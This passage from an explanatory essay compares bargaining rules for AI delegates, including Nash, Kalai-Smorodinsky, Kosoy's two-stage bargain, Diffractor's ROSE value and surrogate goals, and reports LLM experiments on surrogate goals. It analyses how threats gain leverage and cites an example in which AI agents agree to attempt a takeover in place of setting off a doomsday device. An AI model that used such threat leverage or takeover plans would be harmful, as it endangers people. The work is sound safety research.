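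This baseline favours people who would lose least by dying. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A cares only about those units, while B also values being alive as much as 50 units. If A takes *x*, A gains *x* compared with death and B gains 150 − *x*. The Nash solution then gives A 75 and B 25, because B has more to lose if the talks fail.

Harm-seekers do poorly with extinction as the baseline, because nobody gets hurt if the bargain fails. The harm-seekers in the table would get 1% of the resources, however bad the harm they want. But any agreement must give fanatics who care only about hurting others some chance of the harm they want, because the Nash product is zero if any party gains nothing. With population weights, fanatics who make up 1% of the population would get about a 1 in 10,100 chance of it, compared with at least 1 in 100 under the random-dictator baseline.

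The Nash solution can also let a large crowd mistreat one person. Kosoy worries about infamous people whom millions of others want to hurt. Suppose a million people get 99% of what they want from their own lives, and would get the last 1% from seeing one such person punished until he was no better off than dead. The Nash solution multiplies the million small gains together and leaves him with only about 0.01% of the value of a good life.

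Kosoy therefore prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. As Treutlein explains, it rescales each party's utility to be 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at that party's best possible outcome, then selects the point on the Pareto frontier where all parties have the same score. This makes the lowest score as high as possible. In the earlier example, everyone, including the infamous person, gets about 99% of their maximum gain.

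The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects a person whose goal few others share, because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each goal. Treutlein regards this as a flaw. Suppose three players are dividing a surplus, and two of them have the same goal, so that whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third player's goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, which seems fairer to the two players who hold it.

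For the same reason, a single fanatic could do enormous damage. Suppose one person wants only to see everyone else in hell, and the others value hell at −100 on a scale where death is 0 and their best future is 1. If the chance of hell is *q*, the fanatic gets a fraction *q* of his maximum gain and the others get 1 − 101*q* of theirs. These are equal when *q* is 1/102, so everyone else keeps only about 1% of what they could have gained. If the fanatic's maximum gain is calculated only from outcomes that leave the others no worse off than dead, the others keep half. Under the Nash solution, they would lose almost nothing to one such person in a population of billions.

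Kosoy recognised that a few people with extreme values could make the set of possible agreements collapse, and suggested filtering out such outliers. Another participant thought some filtering would certainly be necessary, and gave the example of people who believe, even after careful reflection, that it would be better if nobody existed. If even one such person regards extinction as the best outcome, no agreement in which people survive can improve on it for them, and everyone else is left with no deal.

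The participant saw no principled way to decide whom to exclude, since there may be several choices that would make agreement possible again. If one person would rather die than live in a world with any religion and another would rather die than live in a world without it, removing either would solve the problem. The participant also doubted that reflection would make extreme views rarer, because people often reach unusual moral positions by thinking hard about them. A rule that excluded anyone too willing to accept extinction might remove altruists who worry about futures full of suffering. If willingness to die gives a party bargaining power, parties also have a reason to lie about which outcomes are worse than death.

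### Dai's floor

Dai's remedy for threats is to make each delegate treat nothing as worse than the status quo lottery. The remedy does not change the failure outcome, so the harm-seekers' favourite world stays in the lottery. Whether this floor removes their leverage depends on what it applies to, which Dai's short description leaves open to two readings.

On the first reading, the floor applies to each possible world. With the numbers from Yudkowsky's note, the status quo is worth −0.01 to a member of the 99%, so the delegate values the harmful world at −0.01 instead of −100. If the delegate now works out the value of failure again, it gets

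0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.01) = 0.9899.

Failure now looks almost as good to the delegate as the best possible future. The delegate would give up only about 1% of the resources to avoid failure, whereas before it would have given up all of them, so the harm-seekers have lost their leverage.

They have lost it because the delegate no longer cares much about the harm. Suppose the delegate is offered an even gamble between the best world and the harmful one. The delegate values the gamble at half of 1 plus half of −0.01, or 0.495, while the person it represents values it at half of 1 plus half of −100, or −49.5. The delegate would choose this gamble over a certain 40% of all resources, which would horrify the person it represents.

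The floor can even prevent a deal that would have kept everyone safe. Suppose the harm-seekers value owning everything only half as much as they value the harm. Without the floor and with population weights, the two sides would agree to a safe deal that gives the harm-seekers about 3% of the resources. With the floor, the others' delegates would offer only about 1%. That is worth 0.005 to the harm-seekers, who can expect at least 0.01 from the lottery, so the talks would fail. The others would then face a 1% chance of hell to save 3% of their resources.

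On the second reading, the floor applies only to whole policies. The delegate first works out the true expected value of a policy, including any chance of disaster, and then raises the total if it falls below the status quo. The delegate now sees the danger in the even gamble. Its true value of −49.5 rises only to −0.01, so the gamble looks no better than failure. (The delegate should still choose failure in a tie, since it can no longer tell bad policies from catastrophic ones.)

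This version also stops threats that someone adds to the lottery. In the earlier example, delegates with 10% of the votes announced they would vote for a catastrophe, which lowered the value of failure to the others from 0.9 to −9.1. The floor would raise it back to 0.9. But when the lottery already contains the harm, failure is still worth −0.01 and the harm-seekers keep all their leverage. Applying the floor to whole policies has much the same effect as fixing the disagreement point at the random-dictator baseline.

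### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Kosoy later proposed a procedure that sets aside people's wishes about each other's lives only while it computes the disagreement point. She calls the key step "denosing". For each person *i*, she separates the world into *i*'s own experiences, written *x*ᵢ, everyone else's experiences, written *x*₋ᵢ, and everything that nobody can observe directly, written *y*. If *u* is *i*'s utility function, the denosed version is

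(Dᵢ*u*)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*).

We keep *i*'s own experiences and the unobservable facts as they are, and imagine that everyone else's experiences are exactly as *i* would like. The result doesn't depend on what really happens to other people, so *i* gains nothing by demanding that they suffer.

The procedure then has two bargains:

1. The parties bargain with their denosed utilities, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies.
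2. The AI calculates how much each party would value the result according to its real utility function. These values become a new disagreement point.
3. The parties bargain again from that point, this time with their real utilities. The AI adopts the result as its goal.

In one example, a fanatic and a heretic each value death at 0 and a good life at 1. The fanatic values the heretic's torment at another 200, and the heretic values it at −100. If they bargained with death as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would include about a 1 in 408 chance of torment, and the heretic's expected utility would fall from 1 to about 0.75. With Kosoy's procedure, the fanatic's delegate enters the first bargain imagining that the heretic is already suffering, so it asks only for a good life for the fanatic. Both get good lives, and the disagreement point for the second bargain is (1, 1). The fanatic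 would then like to add some torment, but he has nothing to offer the heretic in return.

The second bargain still allows useful trades. In Kosoy's example, Alice and Bob each have something in their private utopia that disgusts the other. If neither thing matters much to its owner, they agree to remove both. But a majority that disapproves of how other people live could no longer simply forbid it. Kosoy says she would rather accept that things she dislikes happen far away than let others control her own life.

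The main losers are people who want to control how others live, for good or bad reasons. In the first bargain, an altruist's delegate imagines that everyone else is doing well, just as the fanatic's delegate imagines that everyone else is suffering. If someone's life then turns out badly by the altruist's standards, the altruist has to offer something in the second bargain to change it.

Denosing also reduces the need to exclude outliers. Kosoy suggests that people with very extreme values could receive an "amplified" version, which also treats the unobservable facts as ideal. Somebody still has to decide who counts as extreme, because if everyone received the amplified version, nobody's wishes would determine those facts.

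Another participant in the discussion raised a more serious objection about simulated copies. Suppose the fanatic wants to experience the heretic's suffering in complete detail. His experiences might then have to contain a simulation of the heretic in pain. If the AI counts this simulation as part of the fanatic's experiences, the first bargain gives him what he wants, and the torment becomes part of the new disagreement point. The heretic may be horrified, but can only try to get the fanatic to give it up by offering concessions. If the AI instead treats the copy as a separate person, the copy chooses its own experiences, and the fanatic has to live through the heretic's pleasures, which might be terrible for him.

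Kosoy hopes that a more rigorous theory of what it means for the world to run a computation could solve this. The AI would ignore any part of a person's wishes that concerns the running of another person's mind. The fanatic's wish to watch the heretic suffer would then count as satisfied by almost anything he saw. She said the theory still had problems. The participant replied that the fanatic might get around the restriction by describing the copy indirectly. He could ask for an experience with strong evidence that the heretic was really suffering, without mentioning the heretic's mind.

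The procedure also would not protect everyone from harm. Only people alive when the AI starts take part in the bargain, so people created later would have no say. Kosoy accepts that someone could create new people in a private utopia to dominate them, and that this could be bad, though she still prefers it to extinction. Other participants could bargain to prevent it.

### Holding out and choosing the point

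Even with a fixed disagreement point, a delegate can hold out for more by committing to refuse any deal that gives it less than, say, 70 of 100 units. The designer can prevent this by computing the Nash solution directly, but a party may sincerely hold values that have the same effect. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, one participant imagined that 90% of people want future generations to join later rounds of bargaining, while 10% will agree only if they never lose any power. Kosoy expected that this 10% would keep 10% of the power forever, which she considered acceptable in exchange for their support.

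Groups of parties can also refuse a bargain. Treutlein describes three parties who get 5, 5 and 15 if they don't cooperate. The first two could get 8 each by working together, which would leave the third with 5. No possible agreement gives the third party its original 15 and the other two at least 8 each. If the designer fixes the disagreement point at (5, 5, 15), the first two parties would do better to ignore the bargain and make their own deal.

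Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point, meant to keep groups from leaving while still ruling out threats. Each party gets the best it could achieve alone if the others formed whatever groups they liked and made efficient deals within them, even if those deals were bad for the party left out. In the example, this gives (5, 5, 5). An agreement at (8, 8, 5) then becomes possible, and the first two parties would have no reason to leave it. However, the Nash solution only moves from (6, 6, 17) under the original point to (7, 7, 11), so the first two would still do better on their own. The third party loses 6 units from the change, although nobody has threatened it.

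So the third party would object to Treutlein's point, and the first two would object to the original one. Any rule that splits the surplus equally creates this kind of conflict, even without threats, because raising one party's failure payoff reduces what the others get. The delegates can't change the point once it is fixed, but the real parties can fight over it beforehand. A state powerful enough to stop the project could threaten to do so unless the designer chose a point that favoured that state, and the rules of the simulation would not yet apply.

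## Bargaining rules that reward threats less

A designer who doesn't want to fix the disagreement point can let the parties choose what they will do if talks fail, and change the rule that turns those choices into a division. Alex Appel, who writes on LessWrong as Diffractor, has proposed two such rules. He starts from the coco value, under which a party with a new weapon gains half the difference between the harm it could do and what it would lose by using the weapon.

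### The condition Diffractor gives up

Kalai and Kalai's five conditions allow only the coco value, so any other rule breaks at least one of them. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor drops the condition about removing actions. That condition implies that a party never loses by gaining a new option.

His counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If the driver then gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time. The new option makes the driver worse off, which seems reasonable.

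In the proof for the coco value, a party that can take only its most threatening action gets generous terms, and the condition lets it keep them after it regains its other actions. Diffractor rejects this step because he would pay a lot to someone whom nature had forced to do harm, but not to someone who could choose otherwise.

### Kinder fallbacks

In the coco procedure, the parties' fallback strategies define the disagreement point, and the parties split the gain over that point equally. His first proposal keeps this procedure but changes what each party aims for when it picks a fallback.

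Each party must pick a strategy that would serve it best if talks failed, given the other's strategy, rather than one that would put it as far ahead of its opponent as possible. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

In the earlier example, where A can make B lose 60 by losing 20 itself and B can make A lose 10 by losing 10 itself, neither would carry out its threat if talks failed. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 0), and A and B get 50 each instead of 70 and 30.

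Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, a broader class in which the parties can act on a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and a computer can find them efficiently, which isn't true of Nash equilibria in general.

The main difficulty is that a game can have many equilibria. In Kohlberg and Neyman's two-by-two game, the coco value gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. Top-left, which pays (2, 1), and bottom-right, which pays (1, 2), are both equilibria. Both produce the best total of 3, so the players have no further gain to split, and the choice of fallback determines what each one gets. Diffractor had no principled way to choose. One reader suggested that the players also bargain over the fallback, in the hope that each round would leave less to argue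 about.

With more than two parties, a coalition's value also depends on whether the outsiders act together or separately, and the proposal doesn't specify which they do.

Another reader objected that the coco value need not rest on an absurd hypothetical. A driver in Chicken can adopt a policy of going straight if talks fail, the reader argued, because having that policy benefits the driver. The reader also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down. This doesn't help much with a simulated bargain, where the designer decides what happens.

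Kinder fallbacks are also very sensitive to small changes in preferences. Suppose A is almost indifferent to hurting B. If A slightly dislikes it, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each party gets 50. If A slightly enjoys it, the disagreement point becomes about (0, −60), so A gets 80 and B gets 20. Diffractor later wanted a rule under which a tiny change in preferences could only have a small effect.

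### The ROSE value

That rule is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. For two parties that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss decides who moves first. Suppose it is A.
2. A commits to an action, which may involve chance. It assumes that B will otherwise give whatever reply is best for B.
3. A pays B just enough to give the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. A picks the action that leaves it with the most. We can call this amount A's claim, S_A.
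4. A's action may not belong to the best joint plan, which produces a total of V. B therefore offers A its claim, plus a cent, to switch to that plan, and keeps V − S_A.
5. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets in the two orders.

For a given action by A, the amount in step 3 is

(the highest total that B's reply can produce) − (the highest payoff that B's reply can give B).

A gets S_A if it moves first and V − S_B if it moves second, so its ROSE value is

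(V + S_A − S_B)/2.

This has the same form as the Nash division, with claims in place of failure payoffs. In Kohlberg and Neyman's game, the row player can claim 2 by playing the top row, where the best total is 3 and the column player can get at most 1. The column player can also claim 2 by playing the right column, so each gets 1.5.

Diffractor argues for the ROSE value with a case where Alice can only pay money and only Bob can act. Suppose Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him. Under the ROSE value, Bob takes the action with the highest total value to the two of them, and Alice pays him enough that he still ends up with $41. She keeps the rest.

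To prove that this is the only acceptable answer, we first imagine that Bob's only options are a button that produces exactly these payoffs and those of his original actions that give Alice at least as much. Each person can then guarantee their ROSE payoff, and these payoffs add up to the highest possible total. Next, we let Bob destroy any amount of either person's utility, which should change nothing if the rule resists threats. He can now imitate his missing actions by pressing the button and destroying some utility, so we can add them back without changing the result. Finally, we take away the button and the power to destroy. Bob can't gain by losing options, but he can still get $41 on his own, so he gets exactly that.

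The argument applies the condition about removing actions only to Bob. Diffractor has a similar proof for two active parties, but it needs less obvious conditions and he isn't fully satisfied with it.

### The threat example

"Dividing 100 units" doesn't fully define a game, because it doesn't specify what the parties can do. Suppose each party names a division. If they name the same one, they get it. Otherwise, they get nothing.

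If A moves first and names 100 for itself, B gets 0 whether or not it agrees. The highest total is 100 and B's highest payoff is 0, so A's claim is 100. B's claim is also 100, and each gets (100 + 100 − 100)/2 = 50.

Now suppose each party can also carry out its threat alongside any division it names. If A carried out its threat, A would lose 20 and B would lose 60, whatever B replied. The highest total would fall to 20 and B's highest payoff to −60, so A could claim only 20 − (−60) = 80. B's threat would reduce the highest total to 80 and A's highest payoff to −10, so B could claim only 80 − (−10) = 90. Each can claim 100 without its threat, so both do better not to use them. Each still gets 50.

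But describing the same problem differently can change the answer. Suppose A and B produce the 100 units together, and all of it goes to A unless A decides to share. B's highest payoff is then 0, so A can claim 100. When B moves first and works, the highest total is 100 and A's highest payoff is also 100, so B can claim nothing. The ROSE value therefore gives A all 100 units. The answer depends on who holds the units before any payments, which the definition doesn't specify.

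### What the theorem covers

Diffractor proves that giving the parties in any game the power to destroy utility doesn't change anyone's ROSE value. In the modified game, each party takes its ordinary action and also chooses how much utility to destroy for every party, including itself, from zero up to a finite cap. Destroying another party's utility doesn't reduce the destroyer's own. The caps can differ for every pair of parties, so one party may be able to destroy a lot of utility and another none.

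With two parties, A's claim is the highest total payoff minus B's highest payoff. If A destroys 60 units of B's utility whatever B does, both amounts fall by 60, so A's claim doesn't change.

The theorem covers unconditional harm that the threatener doesn't want for its own sake. A party that enjoys the harm can still gain. Suppose hurting B takes nothing from A and gives A as much pleasure as 5 units of the good, while B still loses 60 and has no threat of its own. A's claim rises to 105 and B's falls to 95, because B has to compensate A for giving up that pleasure. A gets 55 and B gets 45. With kinder fallbacks, the disagreement point would be (5, −60), and A would get 82.5.

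Under the ROSE value, A's gain in this example depends on how much A enjoys the harm, and B's suffering doesn't increase that gain. If A enjoyed the harm more than B suffered, measured in units they could trade, any rule that maximised their total would include hurting B in the joint plan.

### Conditional threats

A can also make its threat conditional, hurting B only if B refuses its demand. If the demand can cover only the 100 units, this adds nothing, since A can already claim them all. A can claim more if the parties can also demand things the other already owns. Suppose A demands 160 for itself, leaving B with −60, and threatens to hurt B unless B agrees. B loses 60 either way, so A can claim 100 − (−60) = 160. By the same method, B can claim 110.

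| What the parties can do | A's claim | B's claim | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a division of the 100 units | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Also harm the other whatever it replies | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Also harm the other only if it refuses | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with demands on what the other already owns | 160 | 110 | 75 | 25 |

In the last row, A gets even more than the 70 it would get in Nash's model. The claims are based on the target giving in, so the cost of carrying out a threat never reduces them. This also makes B's threat useful, although it would gain B nothing in Nash's model.

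Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but argues that the benefit depends on how much a threat lets the threatener claim, not on how much it would harm the target. If a new threat lets one party claim $10 more by making the other $100 worse off, the target pays $10 and keeps the rest of the surplus. In the last row of the table, A's claim would stay at 160 even if its threat could make B lose 1,000, as long as B owned only 60 units that A could demand. Diffractor expects that if both sides kept inventing conditional threats, the result would approach an even chance of either side winning outright.

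Some conditional threats also seem legitimate. One reader imagined a burglar who could use a homeowner's gold more profitably than the homeowner could. The homeowner can make burglary less worthwhile by defending the house, and the reader wanted the bargaining rule to account for this. Another reader pointed out that conditional threats are hard to tell apart from conditional rewards, which are essential to ordinary trade.

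In a comment on his proposal, Diffractor announced a stronger successor. The first version turned out to have the same weakness, but he later wrote that a second version provably avoided it and that a lot of work remained. He doesn't seem to have published it, so nobody else can check the proof. The later posts on his author page through December 2024 concerned other topics, and a copy of the page from September 2025 lists no new series on bargaining.

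### The baker

In a further objection, a reader imagined Bob as a baker who can either give a loaf to Alice or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to him, so the ROSE value gives him about a cent for it, however much Alice wants it. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a living.

The reader's own answer, to which Diffractor did not reply, was that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is sure she wants bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. This keeps Bob in business but leaves him almost no profit. It gets complicated when Alice doesn't know how much she will want the bread, because each possible version of her would like the others to cover the cost.

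The cent follows from his theorem, under which the power to destroy utility is worthless. Throwing the loaf away has the same effect as giving it to Alice and then destroying all the utility she gets from it. The coco value would give Bob half of what the loaf is worth to Alice, because he could throw it away without losing anything himself. A rule that ignores this kind of threat also ignores a seller's ordinary power to withhold goods.

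Bob does better in a game where both sides name a price and neither gets anything unless the prices match. Diffractor notes that if a widget is worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer, the rule sets the price at $9 in such a game. For the loaf, Bob would get half of its value to Alice. The designer therefore affects Bob's income by choosing whether he can name a price or can only choose between handing over the loaf and binning it.

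### More than one solution

When the parties can't transfer utility freely, Diffractor looks for ROSE points. Let M_A be the most A could get without pushing B below its failure payoff, and define M_B in the same way. A ROSE point is an efficient agreement at which both parties fall equally short of these best outcomes, once we convert their losses at the rate at which they could trade utility near that agreement. If B would gain *r* units for each unit A gave up, then

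M_B − u_B = *r*(M_A − u_A).

There can be several such points. Suppose the parties can choose between (100, 0), (80, 50), (50, 80) and (0, 100), or any lottery over them, and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. At (80, 50), A is 20 short of its best outcome and B is 50 short. Moving from (100, 0) to (80, 50) gives B 2.5 units for each unit A loses, so the two shortfalls are equal at that rate. The points (65, 65) and (50, 80) also qualify, but only (65, 65) is the Nash solution.

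Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain again to choose among the ROSE points, and repeat this if necessary. In the example, the three points lie on a straight line, so a second round could settle on the middle one. In general, he expects each round to leave less to argue about, so the parties could stop after about ten rounds without losing much. A critic objected that one stubborn party could still threaten to ruin everything over the last small difference. Diffractor replied that nobody can rule out a stubborn opponent, but that the other side can act so that the opponent doesn't gain from being stubborn. He hasn't proved that the rounds always converge, and he is unsure which disagreement points to use in them.

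An advantage of ROSE points is that making failure worse usually doesn't move them. If failure in the example gave the parties (−50, −50), their best outcomes would still be 100 each and the three ROSE points would stay the same. A good alternative to a deal does matter, because it limits what the other side can ask for. If B could get 50 without a deal, A's best outcome would fall from 100 to 80.

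*Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining* (2015) defines a solution without any disagreement point. The solution is the result that well-reasoned play approaches in huge, randomly generated games over the possible agreements. It is Pareto efficient, treats the parties symmetrically and doesn't depend on the units of utility. Threats can't move a disagreement point here, but a party might still influence the solution by adding terrible outcomes, because the method draws uniformly from the whole set of outcomes.

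### More than two parties

Diffractor found that the obvious way to extend the ROSE value to more than two parties can leave a party worse off than it could be on its own. This method splits the parties into two teams in every possible way, applies the two-party rule to each split and averages the results. In his example, a bomb will destroy a shared house unless someone puts a dollar in it. He treats the bomb as a party that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Whichever team includes the bomb has to cover the missing dollar, so almost every team would rather leave that cost to its opponents. The house blows up because the bomb's average is just above −1, while exploding would give it 0.

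His final version puts all the parties in a random order. Earlier parties base their claims on how later ones would respond. Each later party honours the claims of those before it and keeps whatever extra value it adds. Averaging over all orders gives every party at least what it could guarantee itself. The payoffs add up to the best possible total, and identical parties receive the same amount.

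Like the many-party formula of Kohlberg and Neyman, this version gives nothing to a party that contributes nothing and adds up the values of unrelated games. But it breaks their condition that everyone receives the same amount when no group can come out ahead of the rest. No group can do so in the example of the baker and Alice, since Bob can hold both of them at 0, but the ROSE value gives nearly everything to Alice.

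Thirty parties can be ordered in more than 10³² ways. Diffractor suggests sampling orders at random, but he has no efficient way to work out the payoffs for even one order in a large group. He also hasn't proved that a ROSE point always exists when the parties can't transfer utility freely.

### What a designer would have to specify

A designer who adopted the ROSE value would first have to write down the game. For the river treaty, the designer would have to specify whether the upstream state starts with all the water and decides how much to release, or whether neither state gets any until they agree on a split. If water is worth the same to both and payments are possible, the downstream state gets nothing under the first description and half under the second. The same choice of baseline makes it hard to tell a threat from a refusal to trade.

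The designer would also have to decide what delegates may attach conditions to. A delegate that can't make its price conditional on agreement is in the baker's position, but one that can attach harm to any demand keeps much of the leverage the rule was meant to remove. If there are several ROSE points, the designer also needs a way to choose one, since the choice between (80, 50) and (50, 80) matters a great deal to the parties.

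The two-party rule gives both sides equal weight, whatever their size. We can apply it to the harm-seekers who make up 1% of the population, with the random-dictator baseline and the harmful outcome worth −H to everyone else. At H = 10, the ROSE point gives the harm-seekers 6% of all resources, the same as the Nash solution with equal blocs. Their Nash share rises to 100% at H = 198, but their ROSE share stops rising at 50.5%, when H = 99, because their best outcome is then owning everything and a worse threat can't improve on that. Half of all resources is still far too much for 1% of the population. To reduce it, the designer would need to add weights for size, which Diffractor's rule doesn't include, or treat every person as a separate party and find a way to compute the result for billions of them.

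## Surrogate goals and harmless substitutes for carried-out threats

Designers can use a fixed disagreement point or a rule like Diffractor's to make threats less profitable. With a surrogate goal, threats still affect the division, but anyone who carries one out destroys something unimportant.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and coined the term. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

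### An extra goal for threats to target

In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To protect herself, Alice adopts the otherwise meaningless goal of preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter from existing. If she comes to dread such a sphere as much as death, Bob can demand the same payment by threatening to make one. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the sphere will horrify her, but she will still be alive.

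Alice may still lose money, because she takes threats as seriously as before. Baumann offers the idea only as protection against carried-out threats, and says people could combine it with any other defence.

The new goal shouldn't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her, so Baumann picks an object that almost never occurs. She could also object to spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade. The new goal must also be separate from her old ones. If the new goal were preventing murder, a single death threat would target both. Finally, to raise the stakes, a threatener might threaten both to make a sphere and to kill her. Baumann therefore prefers a goal with no upper limit, such as one under which larger spheres are worse.

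Ideally, the change makes threats against Alice neither more nor less attractive, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. If threats became more attractive, she would face more extortion. If they became less attractive, threateners might punish her to discourage such changes, and the punishment would target what she originally cared about.

### What changes and what stays the same

In the earlier example, A and B divide 100 units, and A can make B lose 60 by losing 20 itself. Suppose B's delegate also has a surrogate goal, which makes it count A burning 20 of A's own units as a loss of 60. A can then threaten to burn the units instead of hurting B. The Nash solution uses the delegate's utilities, so the disagreement point is still (−20, −60) and the division doesn't change.

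| | A's payoff | B's payoff, ordinary threat | B's payoff, surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Failure, as B's delegate values it | −20 | −60 | −60 |
| Failure, as B values it | −20 | −60 | 0 |
| Average if 5% of talks fail | 65.5 | 25.5 | 28.5 |

B gains 3 units on average and A loses nothing. But B would average 47.5 if A made no threat, so the surrogate goal recovers only 3 of the 22 units that B loses because of the threat. B loses the other 19 through the worse division.

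In this example, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. B could give A a reason by choosing a substitute that leaves A only 19 units worse off. The disagreement point becomes (−19, −60), and A's share of an agreement rises to 70.5. A then averages about 66 and B about 28, so both do better than with the ordinary threat.

A delegate can do all this without acquiring a new goal. Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general version in which the delegate follows a policy of giving in to harmless threats as often as it would to equally credible real ones.

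### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised the idea. Each player in a game sends a representative, much like the delegates in a simulated bargain. By default, the players tell their representatives to play the game as well as they can. The players could instead agree to rule out some strategies and have the representatives value outcomes differently than the players do. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they guarantee every player at least as much as the default instructions would have.

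The guarantee must hold however the representatives would have played, so the players don't need to estimate how likely a conflict is or agree on what division would be fair.

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to demand most of a territory or concede. Both bring armies, and the payoffs are as follows, with invented numbers and A's payoff first.

| | B demands | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
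| A demands | −50, −50 | 80, 20 |
| A concedes | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

If neither state brought an army, the only change in payoffs would be that both get 0 when both demand. But a state with an army can take all 100 units from a state without one and do a further 60 units of damage, so neither will disarm alone. The two states could instruct their delegates to come without armies and to treat a clash of demands as if each side still lost 50. The delegates then face a game that looks identical to the original. If they make the same choices as before, both states do at least as well in every case, and each is 50 units better off when both demand.

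This argument makes two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which follows Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, calls the resulting link between games an outcome correspondence, meaning that if one game would end in a certain way, the other would end in a matching way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, under certain assumptions about how delegates play, finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

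DiGiovanni and colleagues use a broader definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Let *p* list the strategies that all the players would have used, and let *f* be a rule for changing them. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

U(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U(*p*)

for every player and every *p*, and some player does strictly better for some *p*. This definition covers any change in strategy, not only changes in what the delegates value.

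### Simulated conflict

The parties could also agree to simulate a fight and honour the result. Center on Long-Term Risk explains that the parties would bargain exactly as planned and use the simulation only if they failed to agree. It mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

The Center's example is a negotiation between two AI agents over the values of a more powerful successor. One insists on a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so by default the device goes off. Each agent could keep its demand but add a clause proposing that, if the talks fail, they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The clause applies only if the other agent has a similar one. Here the clauses match, so the agents do that instead. In a version by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the parties agree in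 advance how each outcome of a "token game" will settle the real game, and then play the token game.

The delegates must still bargain as if the fight would be real. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and the war would cost A 10 units and B 50. If bargaining fails, A can expect 50 and B −10, so the Nash solution gives A 80. A simulated war with the same odds and no costs is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If the delegates used those payoffs as the disagreement point, A would get only 60 and would probably refuse the arrangement. If they keep using the payoffs of a real war, A still gets 80 from an agreement, and both sides lose less if bargaining fails.

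But B now gets 20 from an agreement and an average of 40 if the talks fail, so B would like its delegate to make them fail.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat to spend the same amount on hurting the user.

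The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner named David to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to pay for a campaign of damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener might, for example, spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

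The researchers compared four methods.

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one, and gives examples of which threats count.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples until it responds to both threats in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether the text contains a money-burning threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a decision about the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation.
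- A variant of this procedure uses a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the prompt contains only what looks like an ordinary threat.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems, so the experiments don't show how these models respond to threats without guidance.

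For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model gave in. They took the difference between its probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before any intervention and its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards, squared it, and averaged the squares over the scenarios. A true average of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. They corrected the estimates for sampling error, so some came out slightly negative.

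They also checked for side effects, testing whether the models still responded to ordinary threats as before and whether they gave in more often to pointless ones. Another 1,216 scenarios contained no threat but gave the model a chance to stop money from burning, either by accident or on purpose. A model that took its surrogate goal too literally might, for example, campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Finally, they ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness, and asked the models whether they agreed with statements about goals and character.

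| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the response to ordinary threats | Much worse | Best | Close second |
| Leaving responses to ordinary threats unchanged | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Avoiding more concessions to pointless threats | Inconsistent | Generally good | Good |
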